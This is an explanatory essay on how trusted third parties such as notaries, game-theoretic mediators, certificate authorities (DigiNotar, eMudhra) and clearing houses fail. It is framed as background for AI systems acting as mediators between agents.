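# How trusted third parties fail, and what this means for an AI mediator

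## What a trusted third party does

A trusted third party is a person, firm or system outside a transaction whose honesty and competence the participants rely on. Examples include notaries, banks, stock exchanges, auditors, payment networks and the organisations that tell a web browser whether a site really belongs to the bank whose name it carries. People usually don't think about these third parties until one turns out to be careless, insolvent or crooked. Then everyone who relied on it is in trouble at once, including some people who didn't know they were relying on it. Some researchers now propose using AI systems as trusted third parties to mediate between AI agents, so it is useful to know in detail how older ones have failed.

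### Four services

The work comes down to four services, though few firms sell only one of them.

The simplest job of a trusted third party is vouching. A notary watches Alice sign a document and can later testify in court that she signed it herself and did so voluntarily. The recipient doesn't need to know anything about Alice. *Protocol Building Blocks*, a chapter of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, uses the notary as an example. Online, certificate authorities do the same job by signing statements about which cryptographic key belongs to which website. In 2011, intruders used the systems of one such authority, the Dutch firm DigiNotar, to forge these statements.

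A third party that guarantees a payment backs its word with money. Suppose Bob wants to buy Alice's car with a certified cheque. His bank puts a hold on enough of his money to cover the cheque, certifies it and hands it back to him. Alice then relies on the bank's ability to pay instead of Bob's.

Holding solves a different problem in the same sale. Without a certified cheque, Alice won't give up the title to the car until the payment clears, and Bob won't pay until he has the title. So a lawyer takes the title, Bob gives Alice an ordinary cheque, and she deposits it. The lawyer gives the title to Bob if the cheque clears and returns it to Alice if it bounces. He earns the same fee either way, so he has no reason to favour either of them. But he is holding somebody else's property, and he refrains from selling it mostly because he would almost certainly lose his licence.

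A taxi dispatcher carries messages and coordinates drivers. Passengers call the dispatcher, who tells each driver where to go. The drivers don't talk to one another, so they rely on the dispatcher not to send three cars to one corner and none to the next. The dispatcher doesn't own anything of theirs or promise them money, but a wrong instruction can still waste their evening.

How much damage a third party can do depends on what its users let it access. Cryptographers call a party "unconditionally trusted" if it holds its users' secret keys and could therefore read or forge anything they send. A "functionally trusted" party has to be honest and fair but never sees those keys. A notary is functionally trusted because she can lie about a signature but can't take money from anyone's bank account.

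### Why people use a hub

If every pair of traders has to check each other's credit, sign a contract and keep an account, a group of N traders needs N(N−1)/2 relations. If they all deal through one hub, they need only N. For 20 traders, that is 190 relations without a hub and 20 with one, and for 100 traders it is 4,950 and 100. A hub also makes it easier to join, since a twenty-first trader needs one agreement instead of 20.

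If the traders deal in pairs and one goes bankrupt, 19 relations end, but the other 19 traders still have 171 among themselves. If they deal through a hub and it fails, all 20 links end, and so do all 190 possible pairings. The traders could go back to dealing in pairs, but they used the hub so that they wouldn't have to check one another, so none of them has current information about the others and they would have to rebuild it in the middle of a crisis.

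A hub like this is a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops or corrupts everything that depends on it. A shutdown is obvious, but a hub that keeps running and passes on false information can mislead all 20 traders at once, and none of them has kept a second source to compare it with.

Systemic risk is the risk that one party's failure spreads to a whole market or network. For a hub's failure to spread, it must stop others from meeting their own obligations, as when the hub owes money to traders and three of them can't pay their suppliers without it. The failure is a nuisance if the hub's users can wait a day, but if they have payments due by noon, it can bring down firms that never dealt with the hub.

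### A mediator in the game of Chicken

The game of Chicken illustrates coordination, the hardest of the four services to picture. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each must either yield or dare. Each pair of numbers gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Player 1 dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Chicken has two in which one player dares and the other yields, and a symmetric one in which both choose at random. If player 2 yields with probability p, then player 1 earns 6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 4p by yielding and 7p by daring. These are equal at p = 2/3. So each player yields two times in three, each earns 14/3 (about 4.67) on average, and they crash one time in nine.

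A mediator joins the game and announces that it will draw one of three outcomes, each with probability 1/3: both yield, only player 1 dares, or only player 2 dares. It then tells each player only his own part. If both obey, each earns (6 + 2 + 7) / 3 = 5 on average, and they never crash. Aumann (1987) used these payoffs to illustrate the idea in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*.

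Each player does best to follow his own recommendation as long as the other follows his, so nobody has to enforce the recommendations. Such a scheme is called a correlated equilibrium. A player who hears "dare" knows that the other has heard "yield", because the mediator never tells both to dare. Daring earns him 7 and yielding 6, so he dares. A player who hears "yield" knows that the other is equally likely to have heard either word. Yielding earns him (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 on average and daring (7 + 0) / 2 = 3.5, so he yields.

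The gain depends on secrecy, because if the mediator announced "both yield", each player would see a chance to take 7 instead of 6 and would dare. If a coin toss that both players can see decides who dares and who yields, they avoid the crash, but each earns only 4.5 on average, less than with no help. The players can reach 5 only if the mediator knows something that neither of them knows.

That also makes a bad mediator dangerous. Suppose someone corrupts it so that it tells both players to dare. Each reasons as before that the other must have been told to yield, so daring will get 7. Both obey and both get 0. Given the announced rule, neither made a mistake, and neither could have spotted the lie, because an honest mediator also tells each player to dare one time in three. The crash is their first sign that something is wrong, since the honest rule never produces one.

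A greedier mediator would avoid the crash. It could secretly favour player 1 by drawing "only player 1 dares" half the time, "only player 2 dares" a third of the time and "both yield" a sixth of the time. Player 1 would then average about 5.17 and player 2 about 4.33, which is less than the 4.67 player 2 would average in the symmetric equilibrium with no mediator. Player 2 would still hear "dare" one time in three and "yield" two times in three, as under the honest rule, and obeying would still be his best move. Only a long record of outcomes would show him that player 1 dares in half the rounds instead of a third. This is an example of capture, in which a checker, supervisor or mediator serves those it should check, or one side among those it should serve.

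Real people mostly follow a mediator's recommendations if they gain by doing so. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, had subjects play Chicken with slightly different payoffs, and privately sent them recommendations drawn from a distribution that everyone knew. Two of the distributions they tested were correlated equilibria. If both players obeyed, one earned each of them 6.33 on average and the other only 4.8, compared with 5.4 in the symmetric Nash equilibrium. Subjects followed about 75% of the recommendations from the better distribution and 53% from the worse one, according to Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, a review of the field. Another distribution would have earned each player 6.8 if both obeyed, but it recommended yielding so often that a player told to yield did better to dare. Subjects were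 less willing to follow that one too.

So people do check whether the advice is worth taking, but they relied on the odds the experimenters announced, which were true. A mediator that announced a good distribution and drew its advice from a different one would pass the same check.

Even an honest mediator also seems to be of limited use to players who doubt that the others will follow its recommendations. In Cason and Sharma's *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (2007), subjects resisted some recommendations when they played against people, but followed them when they played against robots that always obeyed, even when other humans collected the robots' earnings.

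### Szabo's objection, and the price of doing without

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who had worked on building a certificate authority, thought that designers of security systems were far too relaxed about relying on trusted third parties. *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* (Szabo, 2001) defines a security hole as any weakness that raises the risk of losing what the system should protect, such as privacy, property or the performance of a contract. A designer who writes "a trusted third party checks the user's identity" leaves that weakness in place and makes an organisation that may not exist yet responsible for it. Someone then has to found and staff the organisation, vet its employees, audit its books and pay its lawyers.

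Szabo's evidence is mostly about cost. Verisign, then the leading certificate authority, could charge several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the security software itself cost users a few dollars. Because code gets cheaper every year and vetted staff do not, the third party becomes the main expense in the long run. It also becomes a gatekeeper, because once a standard requires a certificate, whoever issues certificates decides who may take part. Szabo saw the same pattern in the domain name system, the internet's directory of site names. That system depends on a central hierarchy, and he blamed it for most of the disputes over the internet's basic protocols.

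Szabo also recommends replacing "trusts" with "is vulnerable to", a change he credits to Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others. In the earlier examples, Alice would be vulnerable to the lawyer, and the 20 traders would be vulnerable to the hub. These descriptions are still true but less reassuring. Szabo admits that the replacement fails where trust is well informed, as when someone trusts armour that has passed its tests. Much of the trouble with third parties is that it is hard to tell from the outside whether someone's trust is well informed or they are merely vulnerable.

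The essay is limited as evidence because its prices date from the early 2000s and it doesn't count how often third parties fail. It works better as a rule that designers should find every third party they have assumed and estimate its cost before building than as proof that third parties aren't worth what they cost.

Szabo calls existing trusted third parties valuable, and names Visa and the product-safety tester Underwriters Laboratories among them. He says that the economy depends on such firms and thinks that developing countries would gain from access to them. He also concedes that no protocol is completely free of the assumption that some third party can be trusted.

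Removing the third party has a drawback too. One of his preferred substitutes is the mix network, a chain of relays that hides who is writing to whom. The network protects privacy as long as one relay is honest, but it delivers a message only if every relay works. If ten relays each worked 99% of the time, independently of one another, about 90% of messages would arrive at the first attempt.

Another option is to do without a trusted third party and accept some risk. SSH, a program for logging in to distant computers, doesn't use certificate authorities, which leaves a small risk of impersonation at first contact. Szabo knew of no case in which anyone had used that gap to breach an SSH user's privacy. The risk is reasonable for an engineer who logs in to the same machine every morning, but much less so for a shopper typing her card number into a site she has never visited, because an impersonator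 could steal the number at that first contact.

A cheaper option is to bring in the third party only when something goes wrong. Two people can sign a contract without a judge and go to one only if they have a dispute. The judge can then help only if the evidence survives and the cheat still has money. *Protocol Building Blocks* calls such a party an adjudicator. It prefers a "self-enforcing" protocol to either kind of third party, because any attempt to cheat is detected at once and gains nothing, but it acknowledges that no such protocol exists for many situations.

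### Four questions to ask of a failure

Careful third parties cost more than careless ones, and the person who decides how careful to be often doesn't bear the full loss when things go wrong. That person has less incentive to take care, a problem economists call moral hazard. In the Chicken game, the mediator has no payoff, so it loses nothing by sending both drivers into a crash unless somebody outside the game punishes it.

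Outside punishment is also limited when a third party is too big to fail, meaning that closing it would do so much harm that the authorities keep it open after failures that would close a smaller one. The hub was worth building because all 20 traders could trade through it, and that also makes it hard to shut. If its managers know this, the moral hazard gets worse.

Four questions help to compare cases as different as a stolen signing key and an empty client account: what exactly people trusted the third party to do, what failed, who could have noticed the failure and when, and who bore the loss.

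In the Chicken game, the players trusted the mediator to draw from the three outcomes it had announced, but it drew a fourth, the crash. Neither player could have seen this before acting, though someone with access to the draw could have. The crash harmed both players but not the mediator.

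## Certificate authorities and forged website identities

Anyone who runs a network, such as the owner of a café's wireless router, an internet provider or a government, can answer a browser's request for a bank's website and claim to be the bank. Encryption alone doesn't prevent this, because an impostor can also offer the browser an encryption key. Browsers rely on certificate authorities (CAs) to confirm whose key they have received.

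A certificate authority is only functionally trusted because it never needs a website's private key. It can still sign a false statement about who owns a key, and in 2011 this exposed the email of a large number of people in Iran.

### How a browser checks a website

Keys come in pairs. The owner signs with the private key and keeps it secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A certificate is a short file containing a website's name, its public key and an expiry date, all signed by an authority. Before signing, the authority is supposed to check that the applicant controls the website. It is now supposed to do this from several places on the network.

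Certificate authorities use three levels of certificate: root, intermediate and website. They keep the root certificate's private key offline in a safe and use it to sign only a few intermediate certificates. They use the intermediates' private keys to sign website certificates day to day. The Hindustan Times compares an intermediate to an office that issues identity cards, because whoever holds its private key can issue a certificate for any website, just as the office can issue a card in any name.

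Root programs, the teams at Mozilla, Google, Apple, Microsoft and other software makers that decide which authorities to trust, put a list of accepted roots into each browser or operating system. When a shopper opens her bank's site, the check runs like this:

1. The server sends its own certificate and the intermediate's certificate.
2. The browser checks that the name on the first certificate matches the address she typed, and that neither certificate has expired.
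3. It uses the intermediate's public key to check the signature on the website's certificate.
4. It uses a root's public key, taken from its built-in list, to check the signature on the intermediate's certificate.
5. The server signs part of the current conversation with its private key, which shows that it owns the certificate and hasn't just copied it.

None of these steps depends on which authority the bank hired, so a certificate from any authority on the list will pass, even if the bank has never heard of that authority. Choosing a careful authority doesn't protect the bank from this, because the browser has no record of which authority the bank chose. It would have to get that information from another source, which it would also have to trust.

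### One bad authority is enough

Suppose there are n authorities, and each has a probability p of a compromise in any given year, independently of the others. They all stay sound with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of 100 authorities independently has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails that year is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Over ten years it is about 63%. Website identities are secure only if every authority is sound, whereas the mix network described earlier needs only one honest relay to protect privacy.

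The 0.1% is only an illustration, but whatever the true rate, an obscure authority with a few hundred customers adds as much risk as the biggest one if it is equally careless. Removing 50 of the 100 authorities would lower the yearly figure to 4.9%, about as much as halving the risk at each of the 100.

Real authorities don't fail independently, since some run the same software or attract the same intruders. For a given p, this correlation makes a year with at least one failure less likely and a year with several failures more likely. In March 2011 an intruder breached Comodo, a large authority whose certificate business now trades as Sectigo. A few months later somebody left the Comodo intruder's signature in a script on a server at DigiNotar, a much smaller authority.

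### DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. It sold website certificates, electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and certificates for Dutch government services. After the breach, the Dutch security firm Fox-IT examined 265 of DigiNotar's systems. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) is the firm's final report.

The intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011 and spread from there to the office network. On 1 July he reached the part of the network that held the certificate servers. That part had no direct connection to the internet, but DigiNotar's firewall contained many exceptions, and he tunnelled in through machines he already controlled. He first tried to make a certificate on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July.

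DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that signs on request and is meant never to release a key. This gave little protection, because the intruder didn't need to remove the keys to use them. Once staff had activated a key by inserting a smartcard, the certificate servers could request signatures from the module. The intruder had full control of all eight servers, and some of them were signing routine lists automatically during the break-in, so their keys were active. DigiNotar couldn't produce records of when its staff had used the cards, though one card had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout.

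Fox-IT identified 531 forged certificates and warned that there might be more. The intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, which were stored on servers he controlled. Suspicious entries were therefore only weak evidence of forgery, and investigators could not rule out a forgery just because the logs showed nothing suspicious. The software may also have allowed him to copy a genuine certificate, including its serial number, and change only the key. After the intrusion, nobody could rely on any certificate from those servers, even those DigiNotar had issued properly.

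Fox-IT's final report dates DigiNotar's detection of the intruder to 19 July, nine days after the first forgery. Some accounts put the detection in June, before the intruder had forged anything, but the report is more reliable because it came out of the full investigation. After detecting the intruder, DigiNotar revoked the forgeries it knew about and hired a security company. By the end of July it believed it had contained the problem, and it did not warn the public.

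DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered all of Google's sites. Somebody posted that certificate publicly on 28 August, 40 days after DigiNotar detected the intrusion. By then, attackers had been using it to impersonate Google for weeks. Browsers often check with the issuing authority that a certificate is still valid, so DigiNotar's records of these checks gave a rough count of the victims. The checks came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Most of the others that Fox-IT sampled were relays and private-network servers, which people use to hide their location. The number of people affected could be higher or lower, since several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some old browsers never made these checks.

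An official acting for the Dutch state took charge of DigiNotar's operations on 3 September, and the company went bankrupt later that month. The Dutch government had to replace certificates. The attackers may also have read the email and taken the passwords of Iranians who had never chosen to use DigiNotar and had probably never heard of it.

### Certificate Transparency

Google could not have seen the forgery sooner, because only DigiNotar had a record of what DigiNotar had signed, and even that record was unreliable. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says the hack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public, append-only logs of website certificates. The logs make a false certificate hard to use in secret, though they don't stop an authority from signing one.

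An authority sends each new certificate to several logs run by different organisations. Each log replies with a signed certificate timestamp, a promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually a day. The authority attaches the timestamps to the certificate. Many browsers now refuse a website certificate unless it has timestamps from at least two logs.

A log that could quietly delete an entry later would be of little use, so the logs store their entries in a Merkle tree. The log first computes a hash of each certificate, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the certificate. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and goes on pairing until only one hash is left. With four certificates, whose hashes are h1 to h4, the steps are

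h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), top = H(h12, h34).

The log's operator signs and publishes the top hash. To prove that the log contains the third certificate, the operator provides h4 and h12. The person checking computes h3 from the certificate, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines that with h12. If the result equals the published top hash, the certificate is in the log. For a log with a million entries, such a proof takes 20 hashes, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. If the operator alters or removes an old entry, the top hash changes and these proofs fail.

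The logs are third parties too, and a dishonest one could issue a timestamp and never add the certificate. But the log signs the timestamp, so anyone who finds it can prove that the log failed to add the certificate as it had committed to do. A forger would need two such logs to fool a browser that requires two timestamps.

The last part of the system is the monitor, a program that reads new log entries and looks for particular names. If a bank's monitor finds a certificate that the bank didn't order, the bank can report it. This only works if somebody runs the monitor and reads its warnings.

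Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, failed to do this for one of its best-known addresses, 1.1.1.1. Millions of devices use that service to look up websites' numerical addresses, and anyone who impersonated it could send those devices to the wrong place. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had entered the address by mistake while testing its systems.

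All twelve certificates were in the public logs. Cloudflare operates one of those logs and a public page for looking through certificates, but it learned of these from outsiders, about a year and a half after the first was issued. It admitted it should have caught them earlier. It found no evidence of an attack. An attacker would have needed a certificate's private key, a victim whose device trusted Fina, and a position on the network between the victim and Cloudflare.

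Cloudflare was also lucky that Fina had logged the certificates. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that look up website addresses don't, so they would have accepted unlogged ones. This gap mattered much more a year later.

### eMudhra's one-byte keys

eMudhra is a listed company in Bengaluru that was on the trust lists of Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft. On 30 April 2025 its staff held a key generation ceremony, a scripted procedure in which several people together create an authority's keys. They created 16 key pairs for new intermediate certificates, and created them correctly. Eight of the pairs used RSA, an older method of signing, and eight used elliptic curves.

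With elliptic curves, the private key is a whole number d, and the public key is d times a fixed point G on the curve. Computing the public key from d is easy, but recovering d from the public key is infeasible if d was picked at random from the full range, because for eMudhra's type of key d should have 384 binary digits, or about 116 decimal ones. If d is smaller than 256, anyone can find it by computing G, 2G, 3G and so on up to 255G and checking which one matches the public key.

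The private keys behind eight of eMudhra's certificates were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237.

eMudhra had wanted to move the new keys to data centres in the United States and Europe, for customers who needed their data to stay in those regions, but the facilities weren't ready. Sectigo had to sign the new certificates before root programs changed their rules on 15 June, so eMudhra created the keys in India and planned to move them later. Mahadik (2026), reporting on the company's own account in the *Indian Express*, says the staff rehearsed the move at the ceremony with a Python script they had written.

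The script encrypted each key for transport ("wrapping"), then decrypted it, read it back from the computer's memory and made a new key from the result. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* explains that, for the elliptic-curve keys, one line of the script kept only the first of the 48 bytes. The security module now held two versions of each key, one strong and one almost worthless, under nearly identical labels. Staff picked the weak versions when they prepared the certificates. eMudhra signed these certificates with its root key, and nobody noticed the error because even a key equal to 4 produces valid signatures.

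eMudhra then sent the same keys to Sectigo for cross-signing. In a cross-signature, a second authority signs an intermediate that already has a signature from its own root, so that software which trusts only the second authority will accept it too. Sectigo had the public keys in front of it and could have found the flaw in under a second, but it cross-signed all eight in May 2025. The second signature gave users no extra protection, since a browser needs only one valid path to a root. It only added to the number of devices that would accept a forgery.

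*Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) traces the weak keys to two precautions. Customers wanted their data kept in certain places for security reasons, and staff tested the transfer before carrying it out. Hochstein concludes that each additional requirement makes a system more complex and brings its own risks, not that either precaution was a bad idea. The deadline probably didn't help either. The faulty line never ran in the actual transfer that July, and the weak keys that went out were left over from the test.

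### The warning of June 2025

An authority regularly publishes revocation lists, which are signed lists of the certificates it has withdrawn. On 29 May 2025 eMudhra published the first lists for the six new intermediates meant for websites. The signatures were invalid because the keys used to sign the lists didn't match the keys in the intermediates' certificates.

Sectigo noticed and wrote to eMudhra on 3 June, but eMudhra's mail filter quarantined the message. A second message got through on the evening of 5 June. By 07:30 the next morning eMudhra had published new lists with valid signatures.

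The company gave its explanation in Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025), an entry in the public tracker where authorities have to account for their mistakes. It blamed an incorrect "key configuration" in a manual process and classed the problem as an operational or procedural error. Under "where we got lucky", it noted that the new intermediates hadn't issued any certificates yet. It promised to automate the signing and to check every list before publication. Nobody objected on the tracker, and the matter was closed in July.

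The first lists had probably been signed with the strong keys, which staff had meant to use. The second set must have been signed with the weak keys, because the certificates contained those. Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, made this point to NDTV and called it negligence in a certifying authority's one duty. eMudhra had found a mismatch between the strong and weak keys and resolved it by using the weak ones everywhere. Its new automatic check did not help, because it compared the lists with the certificates, which now matched.

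An engineer who asked why each certificate had two keys would have found the answer in minutes. But the question on the tracker was why the signatures had failed, and once they worked, the failure needed no further explanation.

*How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* (Hanno, 2026) describes another near miss that winter. In November 2025, a contributor to badkeys, Hanno's tool for finding insecure keys, suggested that it look for very small elliptic-curve keys. Hanno already had a script that generated the keys up to 16, so the key 4 was on his laptop. He also regularly scanned a public database that contains every trusted intermediate. If he had checked the database for those small keys, he would have found one of eMudhra's. But he wanted a more elegant method that would also catch larger numbers, and he was busy with other work.

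### Discovery and exit

A researcher who calls himself Wayne found the keys on 17 October 2026, while running a different tool against the same database. He signed the sentence "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight keys and sent the signatures to eMudhra and the four big root programs. Only someone with the private keys could have made these signatures, so they proved that he had the keys.

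Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates that same day. eMudhra revoked them on 18 October. Apple blocked them on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th, the day Mozilla made the matter public. Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* gives these dates and reports that Mozilla stopped trusting the root above the eight intermediates, and that about 30,000 customer certificates would need replacing. Root programs don't always act this firmly against larger authorities.

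On 22 October eMudhra's board decided to leave the global website certificate business. Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust* repeats the company's statement that this business brought in about 1% of its revenue. That small share may explain why eMudhra gave up so quickly, and it also means the company had little money at stake in a business that could endanger every website in the world.

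In its full report on 10 November, eMudhra withdrew its October assurance that the eight RSA keys from the ceremony had taken a different path and were safe. The script hadn't shortened these keys, but it had left their secret parts in the ceremony computer's ordinary memory, outside the security module's protection. eMudhra could no longer show that it had handled the keys according to its own rules, and it had revoked all eight on 7 November. The keys had been in use, and one had signed 130 of the 195 website certificates on a list that eMudhra published, for customers including several universities and a county.

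Microsoft said it would remove all ten remaining eMudhra roots from 16 November, and Apple planned to end its trust on 30 November. Google and Mozilla chose to let older certificates expire.

### What the auditors had checked

The weak certificates got through two annual cycles of WebTrust audits, the international standard for checking certificate authorities. India's technology ministry said the accounting network BDO had carried out WebTrust audits of the company and that the ministry had not been involved.

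An earlier report, Digital Age Strategies' *Independent Assurance Report* (2024), covers the key ceremony at which eMudhra created ten root keys in Bengaluru on 8 February 2024. The auditors reviewed the script beforehand, watched the ceremony and tested the controls that protected the keys. They agreed with eMudhra that its staff had followed the script, in a secure room, with several people sharing control, and had generated the keys inside approved hardware. They listed no mathematical test of the finished keys.

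That report is about different keys and predates the faulty ceremony by more than a year, so it doesn't show what the later auditors did. Still, an auditor who worked the same way in April 2025 could easily have missed the flaw. The hardware generated the original keys properly, and eMudhra called the transfer rehearsal "an approved deviation", so the paperwork may well have been in order too. To find the flaw, an auditor would have had to look at the numbers, or compare the key in the certificate with the key the module had first produced.

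eMudhra's report acknowledges that the ceremony included neither check and that either would have caught the error. It adds that the Baseline Requirements, the common rules that browsers impose on authorities, don't demand one. This is a fair point against the rules, although it isn't much of a defence for a company that had written its own software for handling keys. eMudhra also hired the accounting firm KPMG to review the incident, with a report due by 4 December.

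### Whether anyone used the keys

Nobody has shown that an attacker used the weak keys, but they were open to anyone for almost 18 months. Dennis Jackson, the Mozilla engineer who handled the incident, found that AI agents given a simple prompt could recover them on the first attempt.

The evidence is reassuring for the main browsers. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), Jackson's disclosure site, reports that the Certificate Transparency logs contain no entries from these intermediates for the whole period. Firefox, Chrome, Edge and Safari would have rejected an unlogged certificate, so a forged one could not have worked in them without leaving a public record. The logging system, which grew out of the DigiNotar breach, worked as intended in this case.

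Much other software never checks for log timestamps. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked private keys for eight CA certificates* lists routers, programming languages, virtual machines and download tools among the products that needed an update. A forged certificate used against one of these would not appear in any log. Two of the eight intermediate certificates were for signing programs instead of websites, and the browsers' logging rule doesn't apply to programs.

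Such an attack would also have left less evidence than the one on DigiNotar. DigiNotar's intruder had to work on the company's servers, and his victims' browsers then checked his certificate with the company. Someone who knew that the key was 4 could forge certificates on a laptop without contacting eMudhra. He would still have needed to intercept his victims' traffic, which a government or a dishonest network operator could do but most petty criminals could not.

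The Indian ministry said the impact on Indian websites had been "very limited and for a very short interval". The Hindustan Times said it wasn't clear how the ministry could know this. eMudhra's statement that it found no sign of abuse has the same weakness, because the company could not have seen a forgery made somewhere else.

The exposure continued even after the certificates were revoked because many programs never check revocation lists. On Apple computers, Safari blocked the certificates in October, but the command-line tools curl and git accepted them until Apple removed the roots in a later system update. Old routers and payment terminals seldom get updates, and some may keep trusting the key 4 until the certificates expire.

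## How a clearing house gathers risk into one firm

Unlike a certificate authority, which signs statements about other people, a clearing house, or central counterparty (CCP), guarantees their trades. It becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, and if one of them can't pay, it pays instead. Clearing houses handle shares and bonds, but the biggest sums are in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of copper or an interest rate. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, governments pushed derivatives trading into clearing houses so that one bank's failure would no longer leave its trading partners unpaid. As a result, traders now depend less on one another and much more on a few clearing houses.

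### A trade from start to finish

Suppose Bank A agrees to buy 1,000 tonnes of copper from Bank B in three months, at $10,000 a tonne. They send the trade to a clearing house, which replaces their contract with two new ones, a step known as novation. The clearing house sells the copper to A under one contract and buys it from B under the other, at the same price. A and B no longer have any claim on each other.

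The clearing house has no bet on copper, because whatever it loses on one contract it gains on the other. Bignon and Vuillemey (2017), in *The Failure of a Clearinghouse*, call this a matched book and point out that a clearing house has little capital of its own. This arrangement works as long as both sides pay.

In the afternoon A sells 1,000 tonnes to Bank C at $10,050. Both of A's contracts are with the clearing house, so they cancel out, which is called netting, and the clearing house owes A a profit of $50,000. Without a clearing house, A would have two open contracts and would need both B and C to keep their word. The clearing house now stands between B and C, who have never dealt with each other.

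The clearing house asks both of them for initial margin, which is collateral against possible future losses. The amount should cover a bad price move over the few days it would take to get rid of a position. Say it is $1 million each.

Copper closes that day at $9,800. C bought at $10,050, so it has lost $250,000 and pays that to the clearing house in cash. These daily payments for actual losses are called variation margin. The clearing house passes $200,000 to B and $50,000 to A, and keeps nothing.

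The next day copper drops to $8,500, and C can't pay the further $1.3 million it owes. The clearing house still has to pay B, and does so on time. It declares C in default, takes over C's contract, hedges it if possible and auctions it to other members. If copper has slipped to $8,400 by the time a member buys the contract, the loss comes to $1.4 million. C's margin covers only $1 million of that, so someone else has to pay the remaining $400,000.

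Only clearing members, mostly large banks, deal with the clearing house directly. A pension fund or an airline trades as the client of a member. When a member fails, the clearing house tries to move its clients to a healthy member, which the industry calls porting. If that doesn't work, the clearing house has to sell off the clients' positions as well.

### The default waterfall

Each member pays margin and also contributes to a default fund, which the clearing house can use to cover losses left by other members. The order in which the clearing house uses the money is called the default waterfall. Suppose a member fails and closing out its positions costs 100. The order below follows the Bank of England's *2025 CCP Stress Test* (2025).

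| Layer | Pays | Loss still uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| The failed member's initial margin | 70 | 30 |
| The failed member's share of the default fund | 10 | 20 |
| The clearing house's own capital | 5 | 15 |
| The surviving members' shares of the default fund | 15 | 0 |

The survivors lose 15 because of a competitor's bad trades, even if they never traded with it. If they had 60 in the fund between them, each loses a quarter of its contribution and then has to top it up.

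The clearing house admitted the failed member and set its margin, yet it pays only 5 from its own capital. *Euronext, Ice Europe default funds reach new peaks* (Walker, 2026) reports that members' contributions surged at Euronext Clearing and ICE Clear Europe in the second quarter of 2026, and that the clearing houses' own capital didn't keep pace. The size of a clearing house's own share affects how much reason its owners have to be careful.

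Now suppose the loss is 250, which would take a price move far beyond what the margin was meant to cover. The failed member's 80, the clearing house's 5 and the survivors' 60 leave 105 uncovered. The clearing house can then demand more from the survivors, but they haven't deposited this money in advance and might not have it to spare. In its stress test, the Bank of England assumed that a clearing house could call for one more round of contributions per failed member, up to three rounds. With one failure, that raises another 60 and leaves 45 uncovered.

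After that, the clearing house can pay its winners less than it owes them. If it owes them 90 in variation margin that day, it pays them half. British clearing houses told the Bank that cutting or delaying these payments would be a last resort if they ran short of cash. If this isn't enough, the clearing house cancels its remaining contracts and closes, and firms that had bought protection against a price move lose that protection while the price is moving. BIS's *CCP failures* (2018) counts only three clearing house failures in the preceding 50 years.

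### When clearing increases exposure

Duffie and Zhu (2011), in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, showed that a clearing house can increase what traders stand to lose from each other's failures if it clears only some of what they trade.

Suppose Bank A owes Bank B 10 on interest rate swaps, and B owes A 10 on credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against a borrower's default. The two debts cancel, so neither bank would lose anything if the other failed. If only the credit default swaps move to a clearing house, the clearing house owes A 10 and A still owes B 10, and these debts don't cancel. Each bank can now net its credit default swaps across all its trading partners, but can no longer net them against its other trades with the same partner.

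To find out which effect is larger, Duffie and Zhu modeled a market with N dealers and K classes of derivative, in which every pair of dealers has a position in every class. The value of each position is random and averages zero, and all positions are equally risky and independent of one another. A dealer's exposure is what it would lose if its counterparties failed, before counting any collateral.

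Gains and losses partly cancel when a dealer adds up independent positions, so the exposure grows only with the square root of their number. If one position gives an expected exposure of 1, netting K of them with one counterparty gives √K. A dealer with N − 1 counterparties therefore has an expected exposure of

(N − 1)√K.

If a clearing house takes over one class, the dealer nets the other K − 1 classes with each counterparty, and nets its N − 1 positions in the cleared class with the clearing house. The total is now

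(N − 1)√(K − 1) + √(N − 1).

This is lower than before only if

K < N² / (4(N − 1)).

In a large market, this condition requires roughly four dealers for each class. With four classes, the right-hand side is 3.77 for 14 dealers and 4.02 for 15, so clearing one class reduces expected exposure only if there are at least 15 dealers. With 15 dealers, expected exposure falls only from 28 to 27.99. With 10 it rises from 18 to about 18.6, and with 100 it falls from 198 to about 181.

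In the market with 10 dealers, clearing all four classes cuts a dealer's expected exposure from 18 to 12 if four clearing houses take one class each, and to 6 if a single clearing house takes all four. Duffie and Zhu found that one combined clearing house always leaves dealers with lower expected exposure than several specialised ones. But the dealer's whole expected exposure of 6 is then to one firm.

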